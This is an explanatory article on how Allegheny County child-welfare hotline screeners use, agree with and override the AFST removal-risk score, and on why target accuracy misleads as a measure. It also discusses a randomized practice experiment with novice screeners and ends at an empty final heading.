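# How repeated practice changes whether child welfare screeners follow an algorithmic risk score

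## How a child abuse report is screened and what the risk score predicts

Child welfare agencies in the United States run telephone hotlines for people who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. Hotline workers called screeners record each report, known as a referral, and help decide whether to screen it in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation). A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary and intrusive investigation.

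Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have had access to a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which gives referrals a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff may decide against the score, and they often do. It is less clear how practice over hundreds of cases changes their willingness to do so. The effect depends partly on how much the screener already knows when the score appears, and on what the score predicts.

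### From the phone call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls about a nine-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry and whose mother, the teacher thinks, drinks heavily. The teacher may call the county's hotline or the state's, ChildLine, whose staff email allegations to the county. State staff place the allegation in one of two legal categories, which determines whether the county can choose not to investigate.

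A Child Protective Services (CPS) referral alleges severe neglect or abuse as state law defines it, including physical and sexual abuse. The county must begin an investigation within 24 hours, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), and hotline staff cannot decide against it. A General Protective Services (GPS) referral alleges a risk of harm, for example from neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use, and the law lets the county decide whether to investigate. The teacher's call would almost certainly be a GPS referral. Of the 15,768 referrals the county received in 2017, 11,751 were GPS, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The software also scores CPS referrals, but the score plays no part in screening them.

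The screener records the child, any siblings, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the home, then searches the county's Data Warehouse, which links administrative records from many public services. The screener can look up each person's earlier child welfare involvement, mental health and drug treatment, use of homeless services and criminal history. Staff could do all this before the AFST existed, and the county expected them to. But the county gave them little guidance on how much weight to give each record and could not check whether they had looked, so a father's recent trouble with the courts might decide one case and be overlooked in another.

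*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes a process in which the screener reviews the allegations and the family's history before running the AFST, so the screener has probably formed some opinion of the case before seeing the score. County rules require a score before anyone finalises the decision, but screeners have not always followed them. In late 2017, short of staff and facing more calls, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded, and some in the "likely not serious" pile received high scores a week or two later. The county discovered this partly by luck and then set up monitoring. Some referrals get no score because the county has only basic demographic facts about the people involved, which was true of about 10 percent of referrals in April 2017.

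The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides after weighing the details of the call, the score and the screener's view. Before deciding, staff can also order a field screen, which is a visit to check on the child. Because both the screener and the supervisor contribute to the decision, it is harder to infer an individual screener's habits from county records of screening decisions.

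If the supervisor screens the teacher's referral in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, and has 60 days to finish. The investigator never sees the score. The county may then close the matter or open a case for continuing services. In the most serious cases a judge orders the child's removal from the home, but most investigations do not end in removal.

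### From records to a number between 1 and 20

The AFST's builders trained it to predict whether a court would order a child's removal from home within two years of the referral. This recorded event is its predictive target.

The fullest public account of the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), describes its second version. The researchers started with 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral made between April 2010 and July 2014. They trained and checked the model only on the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in. The model therefore estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates. Each record carried 451 variables describing the child, the family, the alleged perpetrator and the referral, including past contact with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services,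 and circumstances at birth. The researchers fitted the model with LASSO, a form of regression that gives a weight of zero to predictors that add little, and it kept 126 of the variables.

For a new referral, the software retrieves the same facts about each child in the household and applies the weights to estimate the child's probability of removal. It then converts that probability into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). The researchers divided the estimates into twenty bands, each holding 5 percent of the child records, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5 percent with the highest estimated risk.

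A rank is easy to misread as a probability. Under the first version of the model, about half of the children in the highest-risk group entered foster care within two years of being screened in, compared with 13 percent of all screened-in children and about 1 percent of those in the lowest-risk group. A child with a top score was therefore about as likely to stay out of care during those two years as to enter it.

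The screener sees only the highest score among the children on the referral. If the nine-year-old in the teacher's call scores 13 and a fourteen-year-old brother scores 16, the screen shows 16. Referral scores therefore tend to be higher than individual children's scores. The scale is built so that scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of child records, but Vaithianathan and colleagues put 24 percent of referrals in the category that requires a score of at least 18 and a child aged 16 or under.

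The model's builders measured how well it ranks children using the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom no court removed. Random scores would achieve 50 percent. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported 76 percent overall, with 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for others. These results make the score useful but far from decisive in any single case.

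The model does not use race as a predictor, although several of its predictors correlate with race. It also does not use the case narrative, which is the written account of what the caller alleged, but from the second version on it does use the type of allegation. The hunger, the drinking and the teacher's reasons for suspecting it therefore enter the model as an allegation type at most. Removal is a proxy for maltreatment, which nobody can measure directly, and it also reflects what caseworkers and judges decide to do.

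### The default at the highest scores, and two meanings of "override"

For most referrals, no rule ties the screener's decision to the score. The screener sees the number on a bar running from green to red, labeled low for 1 to 9, medium for 10 to 14, and high for 15 to 20. The teacher's referral, at 16, is labeled high, but the screener could still screen it in or out without anyone having to explain why.

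When a referral scores 18 or above and at least one child on it is 16 or under, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen in by default. (In an April 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave the age limit as under 16.) A supervisor can still screen the referral out, but must do so explicitly and record the reasons. Under the first version, the county called this a "mandatory" screen-in, putting the word in quotation marks because supervisors overrode it in more than a third of cases.

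The counterpart at the bottom of the scale, the "Low-Risk Protocol", makes screening out the default. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, say this default stands unless a supervisor overrides it, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a recommendation that staff can go against without a supervisor's approval.

In the general sense, an override is any decision against what the score suggests, and agreement is any decision in line with it. Both depend on a cut-off that the researcher chooses. Screening out the teacher's referral, which scored 16, is an override if scores of 15 or more count as a suggestion to investigate, but not if the cut-off is 18. The much narrower term "formal override" means a supervisor's recorded decision to screen out a referral that the tool marks for screening in by default. If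 the brother had scored 18, closing the case would have required one. Because formal overrides come only from supervisors and only from the top of the scale, counting them reveals little about how a new screener responds to a 9 or a 14.

### Versions since 2016

The number has not meant the same thing throughout. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince date the main changes.

| Version | In use from | What the score predicted | Default rules |
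|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 August 2016 | Removal within two years if screened in, or a new referral within two years if screened out, whichever score was higher | "Mandatory" screen-in at the highest removal scores |
| 2 | 29 November 2018 | Removal only | High-Risk Protocol; Low-Risk Protocol for scores of 10 or less with every child aged 12 or over |
| 3 | 23 July 2019 | Removal only, with new data and re-estimated weights | Low-Risk Protocol widened on 26 October 2019 to scores of 12 or less with every child aged 7 or over |

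The change of target between the first two versions matters most for studies of agreement, because a screener who disagreed with the score in 2017 was disagreeing with a different prediction from the one shown in 2020. A high score in 2017 could mean that the model predicted more phone calls about a family, which might reflect only a custody dispute. The county stopped using new referrals as a target partly because screeners noticed that some high-scoring referrals did not look like cases for investigation, and partly because new referrals are the most racially disproportionate stage of the process.

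Staff also influenced what went into the model. The county at first left out the type of allegation, reasoning that screeners could judge the current complaint while the model estimated longer-term risk. It added the allegation type because screeners said this would give them more confidence in the score. The change may have made the score easier to accept, but it also means that screeners and the model now use some of the same information about the call.

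The tool appears to still be in use. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page described it in the present tense as something staff use alongside their experience and clinical expertise. The page gives no version number, but Rittenhouse and colleagues described Version 3 as the latest in April 2024. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is less specific than the target in the technical documents.

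By April 2024, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado were using similar tools. Los Angeles County's child welfare department (DCFS, 2024) has used one since 2021, but at a later step, to sort investigations already under way. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Oregon stopped using an algorithm after critics warned that it might disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for one partly over similar concerns.

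### Why a first reaction may not last

Allegheny County had 23 screener positions in April 2019 and received 11,751 GPS referrals in 2017, which is roughly 500 a year for each position, most of them with a score. How new screeners respond to their first ten scores may not reliably predict how they respond a year later. With practice, they could come to follow the score more often, because following it is quick and going against a score at the top of the scale means persuading a supervisor to write down reasons. They could also come to follow it less often if they keep seeing the same kinds of case with scores that look wrong.

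Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not hear what became of families, whether investigated or not, except in very rare cases of a death or near-death, and conclude that there was "little opportunity for improvement in decision making". In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still listed tailored feedback on overrides among its future tasks. If screeners' use of the score changes with practice, the change therefore has to come from the cases themselves or from colleagues and supervisors.

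## Measuring agreement with the score and accuracy against its target

To find out whether practice makes a screener follow the score more or less, a researcher can fix a cut-off and treat scores at or above it as recommendations to screen in, and lower scores as recommendations to screen out. The agreement rate is the share of the screener's decisions that match these recommendations.

### How the cut-off changes the agreement rate

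Allegheny County sets no default for referrals that score from 13 to 17, or for lower-scoring ones that involve a child under 7, so the researcher decides what counts as the "suggestion" for these. In an invented example, ten referrals score 3, 6, 8, 11, 12, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20. The screener screens in those scoring 8, 12, 16, 17, 19 and 20, and screens out the other four.

| Cut-off | Scores that suggest screening in | Overrides | Agreement |
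|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11, 12, 14, 16, 17, 19, 20 | Screens in the 8; screens out the 11 and the 14 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 16, 17, 19, 20 | Screens in the 8 and the 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 18 | 19, 20 | Screens in the 8, 12, 16 and 17 | 6 of 10 |

The ten decisions are the same in every row. With a cut-off of 10, the screener looks a little lenient, because two of the three overrides close cases flagged for investigation. With a cut-off of 18, the same screener looks stricter than the score, because all four overrides open investigations.

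The choice matters just as much in county data. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) counted 35,697 children in referrals that staff were free to investigate or close between August 2016 and mid-2018. A cut-off at the "mandatory" threshold would have screened in 26 percent of them, and a cut-off at the "high" label 58 percent. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared decisions before and after the AFST arrived and found that staff screened in about 45 percent of cases. That rate did not change with the tool, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. A screener who investigates 45 children in every 100 has to override at least 13 suggestions under the 58 percent rule and at least 19 under the 26 percent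 rule, even when choosing strictly in order of score.

Agreement rates are hard to compare between studies that use different cut-offs. A single study can keep its cut-off fixed, but its agreement rates are comparable over time only if the mix of cases also stays roughly the same. If a screener's later referrals cluster close to the cut-off, where the score gives the least guidance, agreement may fall even if the screener uses the score as before.

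Staff may also fail to notice the cut-off. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, a study of verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extremely high or low ones. A cut-off of 15 treats scores of 14 and 15 as opposite instructions, although such caseworkers would have ignored both. One way to avoid this problem is to plot the share of referrals that staff screen in at every score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this and found a steeper line after the AFST came into use, with more investigations at the top of the scale and fewer at low and moderate scores.

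### Agreement without influence

A screener can agree with a score without having used it. Screeners in Allegheny County had no score before August 2016, yet De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated that they had screened in 58 percent of the referrals that would have reached the "mandatory" threshold. After the score was introduced, they screened in 71 percent of such referrals. Most of that agreement would probably have occurred without the tool, so the 13-point rise is a better guide to its influence.

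*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes the same objection, that simple measures of reliance cannot distinguish between people who correctly tell good advice from bad and people whose own decisions merely overlap with the advice. The problem is greater in a study of practice because novices who handle many referrals may become better or worse at judging them, which would change their agreement with the score even if they never looked at it. To isolate the score's effect, a researcher can record one decision before showing the screener the score and another after, or compare the screener with someone who practises without it.

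A screener may also override a score they trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the predicted risk is one factor in the decision, along with the content of the call, the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the family. A screener may believe that a score of 17 is a good estimate of the chance of removal and still close the referral because an investigator visited the same home two weeks ago.

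### The arithmetic of target accuracy

Agreement with the score does not measure whether a decision was right. To assess that, most studies compare decisions with the score's predictive target. Since late 2018, the AFST's target has been removal from home within two years. Target accuracy is the share of decisions that match the target. A decision to screen in matches if a court removes the child within that period, and a decision to screen out matches if no court does.

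Every decision either agrees with the model's suggestion or overrides it. When the screener agrees, the decision is right exactly when the model is right. When the screener overrides, the decision is right exactly when the model is wrong, because there are only two options. Adding the two cases gives

target accuracy = P(agree) × P(model right given agree) + P(override) × P(model wrong given override)

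where P stands for the share of cases. It helps to compare this with a screener who always follows the model and so has exactly the model's accuracy. Each override of a wrong suggestion gains one correct decision, and each override of a right suggestion loses one. The formula can therefore take another form:

target accuracy = model's accuracy + P(override) × (2 × P(model wrong given override) − 1)

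The term in brackets is positive only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Likewise, any extra overrides that a screener adds with practice raise target accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of those extra cases, however good the earlier overrides were.

In an invented example, a model matches its target in 75 of 100 cases. A screener overrides 30 of its suggestions, 10 of which are wrong. The screener agrees with the model in the other 70 cases, including its remaining 15 errors, so 55 of those decisions are correct. Adding the 10 correct overrides gives the screener a target accuracy of 65 percent, 10 percentage points below the model alone.

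This screener's 30 overrides did better than chance. A third of them corrected an error by the model, whereas a quarter would have done so if the cases had been picked at random. But half must correct errors for the screener to break even, so the screener would have to find a group of cases in which the model errs twice as often as usual. That becomes harder as the model gets more accurate. A person can therefore have a real, modest ability to spot the model's mistakes and still lower target accuracy by acting on it.

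Now suppose a panel of experts reads all 100 cases and decides which families needed an investigation. By the panel's standard, the model is right in 65 cases, and 20 of the same 30 overrides correct the model's errors.

| Correct decisions in 100 invented cases | Predictive target as standard | Expert panel as standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75 | 65 |
| Screener, in the 70 cases of agreement | 55 | 55 |
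| Screener, in the 30 overrides | 10 | 20 |
| Screener, all cases | 65 | 75 |

The same overrides lower accuracy by ten points against the predictive target and raise it by ten against the panel. This can happen even if the panel and the target agree in 90 of the 100 cases, provided that the other ten are all overrides. The disagreements are likely to fall there, because a thoughtful screener has reason to depart from a removal score when removal is a poor guide to need. If the screener had started out following every suggestion and had learned to make these 30 overrides through practice, a study that used only the predictive target would report that practice made the screener's decisions worse.

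### Why small differences in target accuracy are fragile

Target accuracy also counts every error equally, whether the screener missed a child in danger or sent an investigator to a family that did not need one, though few people would weigh those errors the same. And because removal is uncommon, screeners can score well by closing referrals. About 13 percent of screened-in children entered foster care within two years under the AFST's first version, so closing all of those referrals would have matched the recorded removal outcome about 87 percent of the time.

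The same arithmetic helps explain why accuracy figures from Allegheny County look so poor. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions of workers using the AFST with a rule that screens in every child in the tool's "high" band. The rule was accurate for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. A rule that sends more than half of all children to investigation, when courts remove far fewer, will produce many "errors" however well the score ranks the children.

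The tool's 4.5-point advantage disappeared when Stapleton and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer dataset, which the county sent them in April 2022. The new dataset identified individual children more reliably and had a better marker for families whose cases were already open. The number of children in the analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697. The tool alone was accurate for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent, and the researchers concluded that the data did not show which was more accurate, even by the tool's own targets. A change of a few points in target accuracy after practice deserves the same caution when it comes from administrative records, because decisions about which records to exclude can change the result by more than that.

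### Removal as a proxy

Suppose the county investigates the teacher's referral about the hungry nine-year-old. The investigator finds an empty kitchen and a mother who is drinking, and arranges treatment for her and regular meals for the children. The children stay at home and do well. Most people would say the hotline was right to screen the referral in, but the decision counts as a mistake when measured against the predictive target, because no court removed a child.

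In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome a decision-maker cares about, which often nobody can observe, from the recorded outcome that a model predicts in its place. Any systematic difference between the two is measurement error in the outcome. Removal is an imperfect proxy for a child's risk of harm because it reflects the decisions of caseworkers and judges, and it leaves out children whose risk the agency can reduce in other ways.

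The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare by Alexandra Chouldechova and others, helps separate this problem from ordinary prediction error. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what problems remain. A perfect predictor of removal would assign the lowest risk to the nine-year-old whose family needed only treatment and food. A screener who always followed it would have a target accuracy of 100 percent and would close every referral of that kind. Better prediction cannot fix this, because the problem lies in the choice of removal as the target.

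De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, provide some evidence of how large the gap is in practice. They used 46,544 Allegheny County referrals from 2010 to 2014, before any score existed, to train one model to predict removal and another to predict whether the hotline worker had screened the referral in. They then checked the outcomes of the quarter of investigated cases that each model ranked highest. The removal model was clearly better at finding children who later entered foster care, but the model of workers' decisions was substantially better at finding cases in which the investigator confirmed the allegation or the agency offered the family services. Hotline workers had evidently been responding to kinds of need that a removal model gives low priority.

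That does not prove the workers were right. Confirmed allegations and offers of services are also proxies, and they partly reflect the judgment of investigators, who belong to the same agency as the hotline workers and may share its habits. Still, these outcomes show that a screener who overrides a low removal score may be picking out cases that the agency later treats as serious.

### When the screening decision changes the outcome

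Removal is also a flawed measure because the screener's decision affects it. During an investigation, a caseworker enters the home and may find grounds for removal, whereas if the county closes the referral, removal can usually follow only from a later report. Screening in can therefore make removal more likely, and the removal then seems to confirm the decision that helped cause it.

The effect is easiest to see by imagining that for each child one could know what would happen under both decisions.

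| Would a court remove the child after an investigation? | Would a court remove the child without one? | How screening in counts | How screening out counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Right | Right |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |

Target accuracy works as intended only for children whose outcome doesn't depend on whether they are investigated. The screener's decision always counts as right if an investigation would cause a removal, and always counts as wrong if an investigation would bring help that prevents one. Yet helping children stay safely at home is one of the strongest reasons for having a hotline.

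The screener's decision can change the outcome used to judge it, which distorts the count of good and bad overrides. Suppose a screener opens an investigation when the score favours closing the referral. If the investigation itself leads to a removal, the override is counted as correcting a model error, even though the model would have been counted as right had the referral been closed. If the investigation prevents a removal, the override is counted as needless. The bias can favour the screener or the model, and its size depends on how many children there are of each kind. Those numbers can't be observed in any dataset because each child experiences only one of the two decisions.

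Guerdan and colleagues call the effect of the decision on the outcome an intervention effect. They use the term selective labels problem for the fact that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only in cases that staff screened in. The AFST's builders avoided part of the difficulty by training the model only on screened-in children, but such a model gives a low score to a child whom an investigation would keep out of care. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Amanda Coston and others showing that models of this type underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from the intervention.

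Experiments that replay past referrals avoid part of the problem, because the outcome is already on file and participants' decisions can't change it. But the original screener's decision may have changed it. A participant who wants to investigate a referral that the county closed in 2015 may be marked wrong because nobody investigated it then.

Most research on how people use algorithmic advice leaves out these complications. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that 66 of them treated the recorded outcome as the outcome that mattered, gave people no information that the model lacked, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. One of the 66 asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture. The true count does not depend on anyone's guess, so accuracy is easy to define and habitually overriding good advice is clearly a mistake. It is risky to interpret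 accuracy and overrides the same way at a hotline, where these complications are present.

### Whether falling target accuracy is a loss

Some researchers would still keep the predictive target as the main standard, and they have good reasons. The target is fixed before the screener decides, so the screener cannot redefine it afterwards. If a decision is correct whenever it served the screener's aim, almost any override can be defended, including one based on dislike of the software or prejudice about the neighbourhood. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the county chose removal partly because it is so serious, and partly because such a serious step is less subject to noise and to one person's idiosyncrasies. Statistical models have also predicted outcomes better than experts in many studies, which is a reason to doubt experts who feel sure that they know better.

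Screening decisions made before the AFST give this some support. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The department presents this as a sign of inconsistency, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the risk levels come from the same kind of model whose authority is in dispute, and some of the decisions may have rested on what the caller said. Still, it is hard to believe that the caller's account justified all of them.

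Experts on a panel can also agree because they share a bias, and such a panel would rate a screener's decisions favorably for reflecting the same bias. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and their co-authors tested the effect of shared bias using simulated triage staff and real emergency-room records. Their method trains a model on expert decisions where the experts nearly always agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. It performed well when the experts' errors were scattered. But when every simulated expert turned away every woman, the model's area under the curve dropped to 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for a model trained on recorded outcomes alone.

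The argument against a fixed target is that it can penalize good work just as consistently. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers only by the AFST's benchmarks to scoring a player at "a game they are not actually playing". The workers in their study did not accept the tool's predicted outcomes as the measure of a good decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if screeners came to investigate only where removal was likely, the agency could miss children whom other kinds of help would protect, and families could come to see it as an adversary. Training that rewarded accuracy against the target would push new screeners toward investigating only those cases.

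The dispute is about why target accuracy fell, which the accuracy figure alone cannot show. The fall could reflect warranted scepticism towards a model that predicts the wrong thing, or algorithm aversion, a tendency to dismiss a model's advice even when it is useful. Guerdan and colleagues reported in 2023 that no experiment had yet established how to distinguish the two. They recommend judging decisions by several outcomes. For screening, these could include confirmed allegations, services and repeat referrals as well as removal. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, uses harm to children. If a screener's new overrides do worse on removal but better on most other outcomes, the proxy is more likely to be the problem. If they do worse on every outcome, the screener's judgement has probably declined. The researcher has to choose the outcomes in advance so that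 the screener's defenders cannot pick whichever one looks best.

Another approach is to examine how the screener reached the decision. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following a model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, which requires an agreed answer for every case. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) argue that child maltreatment screening has no such answer, because no single label captures both what the model predicts and what the screener is trying to do. They propose the term "critical use" for weighing a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. Under this definition, an override based on a detail in the case narrative can be sound even if no removal follows. Their experiment therefore examined whether novices came to disagree with the model in the way experienced workers do.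 This comparison is only as reliable as the experienced workers' judgment.

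## The experiment on repeated practice with novice screeners

The idea of giving novices practice cases came from fieldwork at the Allegheny County hotline. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues found that staff had little or no opportunity to learn about the AFST or how to work with it. Staff also thought mainly about a child's immediate safety, while the AFST score predicts an event up to two years away. The county meant the two to complement each other, but staff were unsure how to combine them.

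Much research on this kind of problem tries to design better explanations that a person can take in at a glance. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, suggest that longer periods of learning, or deliberate practice with feedback, may serve some learning goals better. They borrow backward design from teaching, which means deciding first what the learner should be able to do, then how to measure it, and then what the exercise should be. One of their goals for screeners was to identify cases where a model may be more or less reliable.

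Their workshop paper outlines two exercises. In one, a worker decides real past cases with the model's prediction available and gets immediate feedback, without mistakes affecting any family. In the other, the worker guesses the score a case will receive and immediately learns how close the guess was.

The guessing exercise is easy to grade because the score is the right answer. Grading the decision exercise is harder, since someone has to choose which decisions count as correct. Feedback based on the predictive target rewards workers for predicting removal. The paper's objection is that measuring workers this way assumes they should "learn to act like the system would".

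### What the novices learned to do

In a randomized online experiment in 2023, Kawakami and colleagues had novices make a series of child maltreatment screening decisions with a model's help, as accelerated, low-stakes practice. Participants also explained their decisions, and the researchers read the explanations for signs of how participants were using the model's prediction.

With practice, the novices came to disagree with the model in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The paper's abstract gives no figures for this main result, and the novices could have ended up overriding the model more or less often than at the start. Target accuracy could also have risen or fallen, depending on how often the model was wrong in the cases where novices changed their minds.

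The importance of the resemblance depends on what "pattern" means, because two people can override the model equally often but on entirely different referrals. In an invented example, experienced workers override the model on 30 of 100 referrals. A novice who, before practice, overrides 10 at random would choose about 3 of those 30. Both would follow the model on about 63 other referrals, so the novice would make the same decision as the experienced workers on about 66 of the 100. The table compares this novice with three possible results of practice.

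| Novice in the invented example | Overrides | Overrides shared with experienced workers | Same decision as experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10 | 3 | 66 of 100 |
| After practice: bolder, no more discerning | 30 | 9 | 58 of 100 |
| After practice: more discerning, no bolder | 10 | 8 | 76 of 100 |
| After practice: bolder and more discerning | 30 | 24 | 88 of 100 |

The novice in the second row still chooses overrides at random and agrees with the experienced workers less often than at the start. But this novice now overrides exactly as often as they do and shares three times as many overrides with them as before, so comparing override rates or counting shared overrides would wrongly suggest that practice had worked. The proportion of a novice's overrides that experienced workers would also make is better evidence of learning. It stays at 30 percent in the second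 row and rises to 80 percent in the last two.

The direction of overrides also matters, because a screener who investigates low-scoring referrals is making a different kind of judgment from one who closes high-scoring referrals, even if both override the score 30 times.

### What the written explanations add

From the explanations, Kawakami and colleagues found that novices used the case narratives, which the model could not process, to learn when to rely on its predictions and when not to.

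The teacher's referral about the hungry nine-year-old shows why a narrative can matter. Suppose the teacher adds that the children's grandmother moved in last week, cooks every evening and has taken the mother to a treatment clinic. The AFST would still give the referral a 16. A referral with a score of 5 might contain a neighbour's account of a toddler alone beside a main road at midnight. The tool would have the type of allegation, but not where the toddler was or at what time.

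This makes it less likely that the novices were merely becoming contrary. But stated reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can decide first and look for support afterwards, and a narrative nearly always contains some. Having to write an explanation may also have made participants consult the narrative more often than they otherwise would have, in which case the writing would account for some of the effect.

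A stricter test would give two groups the same referral with the same score and change one detail of the narrative. If more people close the case when the narrative mentions the grandmother's arrival, the narrative has influenced the decision, regardless of the reasons they write down. If practice teaches people to use narratives, the gap between the groups should be wider late in the session than early on. Someone who reads carefully from the first case could cite narratives throughout without having learned anything about the model.

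### Critical use and reliance judged by outcomes

Outcome-based definitions of appropriate reliance can also consider the person's initial judgment. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliance as appropriate when a person who was initially wrong follows a model that is right, or when a person who was initially right ignores a model that is wrong.

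Whether a screener's decision was right still depends on the outcome used to judge it, as it does for target accuracy. If a screener insists on investigating a referral that scores 5, and the family turns out to need help but no court removes the child, the decision was wrong when judged by removal but right when judged by need.

Critical use, Kawakami and colleagues' alternative, concerns how a person weighs the prediction. Two screeners might both close the teacher's referral despite its score of 16. One has read about the grandmother and thinks the danger has passed. The other dislikes the software and has hardly looked at the narrative. They would have to get the same result on any outcome measure, because they made the same decision about the same family, but only the first has used the score critically. A third screener might read about the grandmother, doubt that the arrangement will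 last, and investigate, in line with the score. This is also critical use, although it would count as simple agreement in county data.

The definition requires knowledge that the model lacks, so the screener needs a fair idea of what information the model already uses. Suppose a screener sees a score of 12, remembers that the father has been in jail, and decides that the family must be more dangerous than the score implies. The AFST draws on jail records, so the screener may be counting the same fact twice. The type of allegation raises a similar problem, since the second version of the tool added it. Reading narratives closely doesn't help prevent this mistake, but the score-guessing exercise might, because a person who can predict scores fairly well must have some grasp of which facts change them.

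### Can a process standard show that an override was good?

A screener can weigh outside knowledge carefully and still make the wrong decision. A case narrative is one caller's version of events, passed on by whoever took the call. The caller may be a frightened teacher or a parent in a custody fight, and a vivid account may be less reliable than a dull one. Someone who learns to trust narratives over scores could become more thoughtful and make worse decisions, so critical use alone doesn't show whether decisions have improved.

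Kawakami and colleagues argue that the outcome standard also fails when no single label fits both what the model predicts and what the screener is trying to achieve, and they see the same problem in criminal justice and healthcare. Their 2022 workshop paper had already suggested that researchers instead work out measures of success with the workers, and involve community members and agency leaders. Those measures might reflect the workers' objectives, or a mixture of theirs and the system's.

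This is a good argument against grading screeners on removals alone, but a much less convincing one for using experienced workers as the standard. Staff in Allegheny County had hardly any training in the tool, which limited their ability to judge how far to rely on it, according to the group's own workshop paper. They know a great deal about families and referrals, but it is doubtful that they can tell when a statistical model is likely to fail. Novices who come to resemble them may pick up real expertise along with habits that nobody has checked.

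Historical cases can help show whether the overrides that novices and experienced workers share reflect expertise. A researcher can check those overrides against several recorded outcomes besides removal, though each outcome is an imperfect measure. If the shared overrides did no better than chance on any of them, it would be hard to keep calling the pattern expertise.

### Other explanations for the change

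Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from how the researchers treated each group. It helps less when comparing the same people's early and late decisions, because things other than practice also change between the early and late cases.

**Fatigue** is the least plausible alternative to learning as an explanation. A tired participant might accept every suggestion, or stop reading the narratives and click more or less at random. Either would make the novice's decisions less like those of experienced workers, who read the cases. Fatigue could look like learning only if the researchers measured resemblance by the override rate alone, since careless clicking can produce almost any rate.

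Case order is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the later referrals in a session happened to include several whose narratives plainly contradict the score, novices and experienced workers would both override more often, and on the same referrals. Novices would then resemble experienced workers more closely without having learned anything. Random assignment to groups does not remove this problem if every group sees the cases in the same order. Shuffling the order for each participant removes it, as does comparing practised novices with newcomers who see the late cases first.

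Participants may also grow bolder, rejecting predictions more readily after earlier rejections had no ill effect, as is always the case in an online exercise. The bolder novice in the table illustrates this by overriding more predictions without getting better at choosing which ones to override. Resemblance on individual cases would count against this explanation, but similar override rates would not.

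Whether the novices could have been imitating feedback depends on what the feedback contained. If a practice exercise tells novices what experienced workers decided, they may copy a rule of thumb such as "always investigate when the child is under five". If it tells them whether a court removed the child, copying would bring their decisions closer to the outcome the algorithm predicts, which would not explain why they increasingly resembled workers who pursue other aims. Imitating feedback would be a different finding from learning by handling cases, and it would be less relevant to Allegheny County's screeners, who hardly ever hear what happened to a family.

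The most interesting alternative explanation is that novices learned to screen referrals but learned nothing specific about the model. As their judgment improved, their decisions would have become more like those of experienced workers, and their disagreements with the score would have changed too. To separate the two explanations, some novices would have to practise without the score and see it only afterwards. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, makes a similar comparison between AI help during training, during the later task, and at both stages. Its rationale is that training gives learners an initial understanding of the task, which helps them evaluate each prediction. If the same holds for screening, novices who had practised without the score might disagree with it sensibly the first time they saw it, and what looks like skill with the tool would mostly be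 skill at reading referrals.

### From practice cases to a hotline

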